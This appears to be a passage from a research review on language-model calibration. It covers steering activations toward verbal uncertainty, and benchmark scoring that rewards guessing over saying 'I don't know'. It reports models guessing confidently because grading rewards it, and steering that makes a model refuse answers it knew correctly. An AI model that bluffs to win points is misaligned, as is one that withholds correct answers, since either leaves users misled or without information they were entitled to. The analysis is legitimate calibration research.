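where SU is semantic uncertainty divided by its largest possible value, VU is verbal uncertainty, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and a maximum. If semantic uncertainty is 0.45 and verbal uncertainty is 0.10, the gap is 0.35. The maximum for this model is 1.0, so α is 0.35. If the verbal uncertainty were 0.60, the gap would be negative and α would be 0, so the method never makes a reply more assured.

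The maximum was 0.4 for Mistral-7B, 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. Both uncertainties lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 and the last two limits would never take effect. The researchers may have scaled up the gap for those models without including the scaling in the formula.

The same direction can produce hedges at low strength and refusals at high strength. In one example, the model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River, and its original answer, the Harlem River, was correct. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it still named the Harlem River but added that it wasn't certain. At 1.4, it declined to answer.

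The next table gives the averages over the three question sets. Before steering, almost no wrong answers contained a hedge.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after steering | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
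| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Ji and colleagues aim for nuanced hedges instead of refusals, but in Llama-3.1-8B most of the improvement came from refusals. Confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, of which 3.4 became hedged wrong answers and 6.7 became refusals. Refusals also replaced 2.1 points of correct answers. This is better than refusing at random, which would have removed more correct answers than wrong ones. In Qwen and the larger Llama, hedging accounted for more than half of the fall in confident wrong answers.

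Would any disturbance of the activations have done the same? To find out, the researchers added random vectors of the same strength to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Confident wrong answers | Before | Random vectors | Verbal uncertainty direction | Direction, with strength set by probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

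On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three-quarters of the reduction, so the direction itself contributed little there. On the other two sets, they achieved less than half of it. The direction also raised the average verbal uncertainty of wrong answers on all three sets (from 0.61 to 0.73 on PopQA, for example), while random vectors left it almost unchanged.

The last column shows a version that uses less compute because it estimates both uncertainties with probes on the question instead of sampling ten answers. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it did worse than random vectors whose strength came from sampled answers. Good estimates of when to intervene, and how strongly, seem to matter at least as much as the direction.

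Steering is meant to produce faithful calibration, and it succeeds by that standard. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty from 0.34 to 0.55. The effect of steering on accuracy depends on how well semantic uncertainty predicts errors. When the model makes the same mistake every time, as with the "6" in the division problem, semantic uncertainty is 0 and steering adds no verbal uncertainty.

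Steering can also make the model withhold a correct answer. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in all four samples that Ji and colleagues print, but the jockey and winning time differed between samples. These differences raised the semantic entropy to 1.83, or 0.79 on the scale from 0 to 1, and after steering, the model declined to name the horse.

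### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers may not keep even a good calibration method if they choose models by tests that reward guessing over expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests do this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

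When Finlay and colleagues rewarded the 30B model only for correct answers to mathematics problems, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 52.6% to 57.4%. But the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.298 to 0.418, and the AUROC fell from 0.597 to 0.509. The reward didn't penalize the model for expressing doubt, so its confidence became uninformative as a side effect.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a threshold t to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" costs nothing. If its chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

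q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. Take a model with a 60% chance of being right:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

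This proposal is closely related to the rewards for stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the model state a confidence p and treats its response as an answer at every threshold t below p and as a refusal at every threshold above p. Multiplying the scores at each threshold by 2(1 − t) keeps the penalties finite, so that a correct answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection.

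The argument applies more clearly to refusals than to hedges. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I think it was 1954" gets the same score as "1954" if the grader accepts the hedged form. Such a test gives models no reason to hedge well or to avoid hedging. The proposed thresholds don't change this, because answers are still graded only as correct, wrong or "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. They doubt that explicit probabilities are always the solution, since these can produce unnatural sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

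The scheme is least suited to doubts about what the question means. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is a mistake, but nobody can identify it from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition of an error. A model that asks which kind of phone the user means would score zero at best, the same as for "I don't know", although its question could lead to a correct answer in the next turn.
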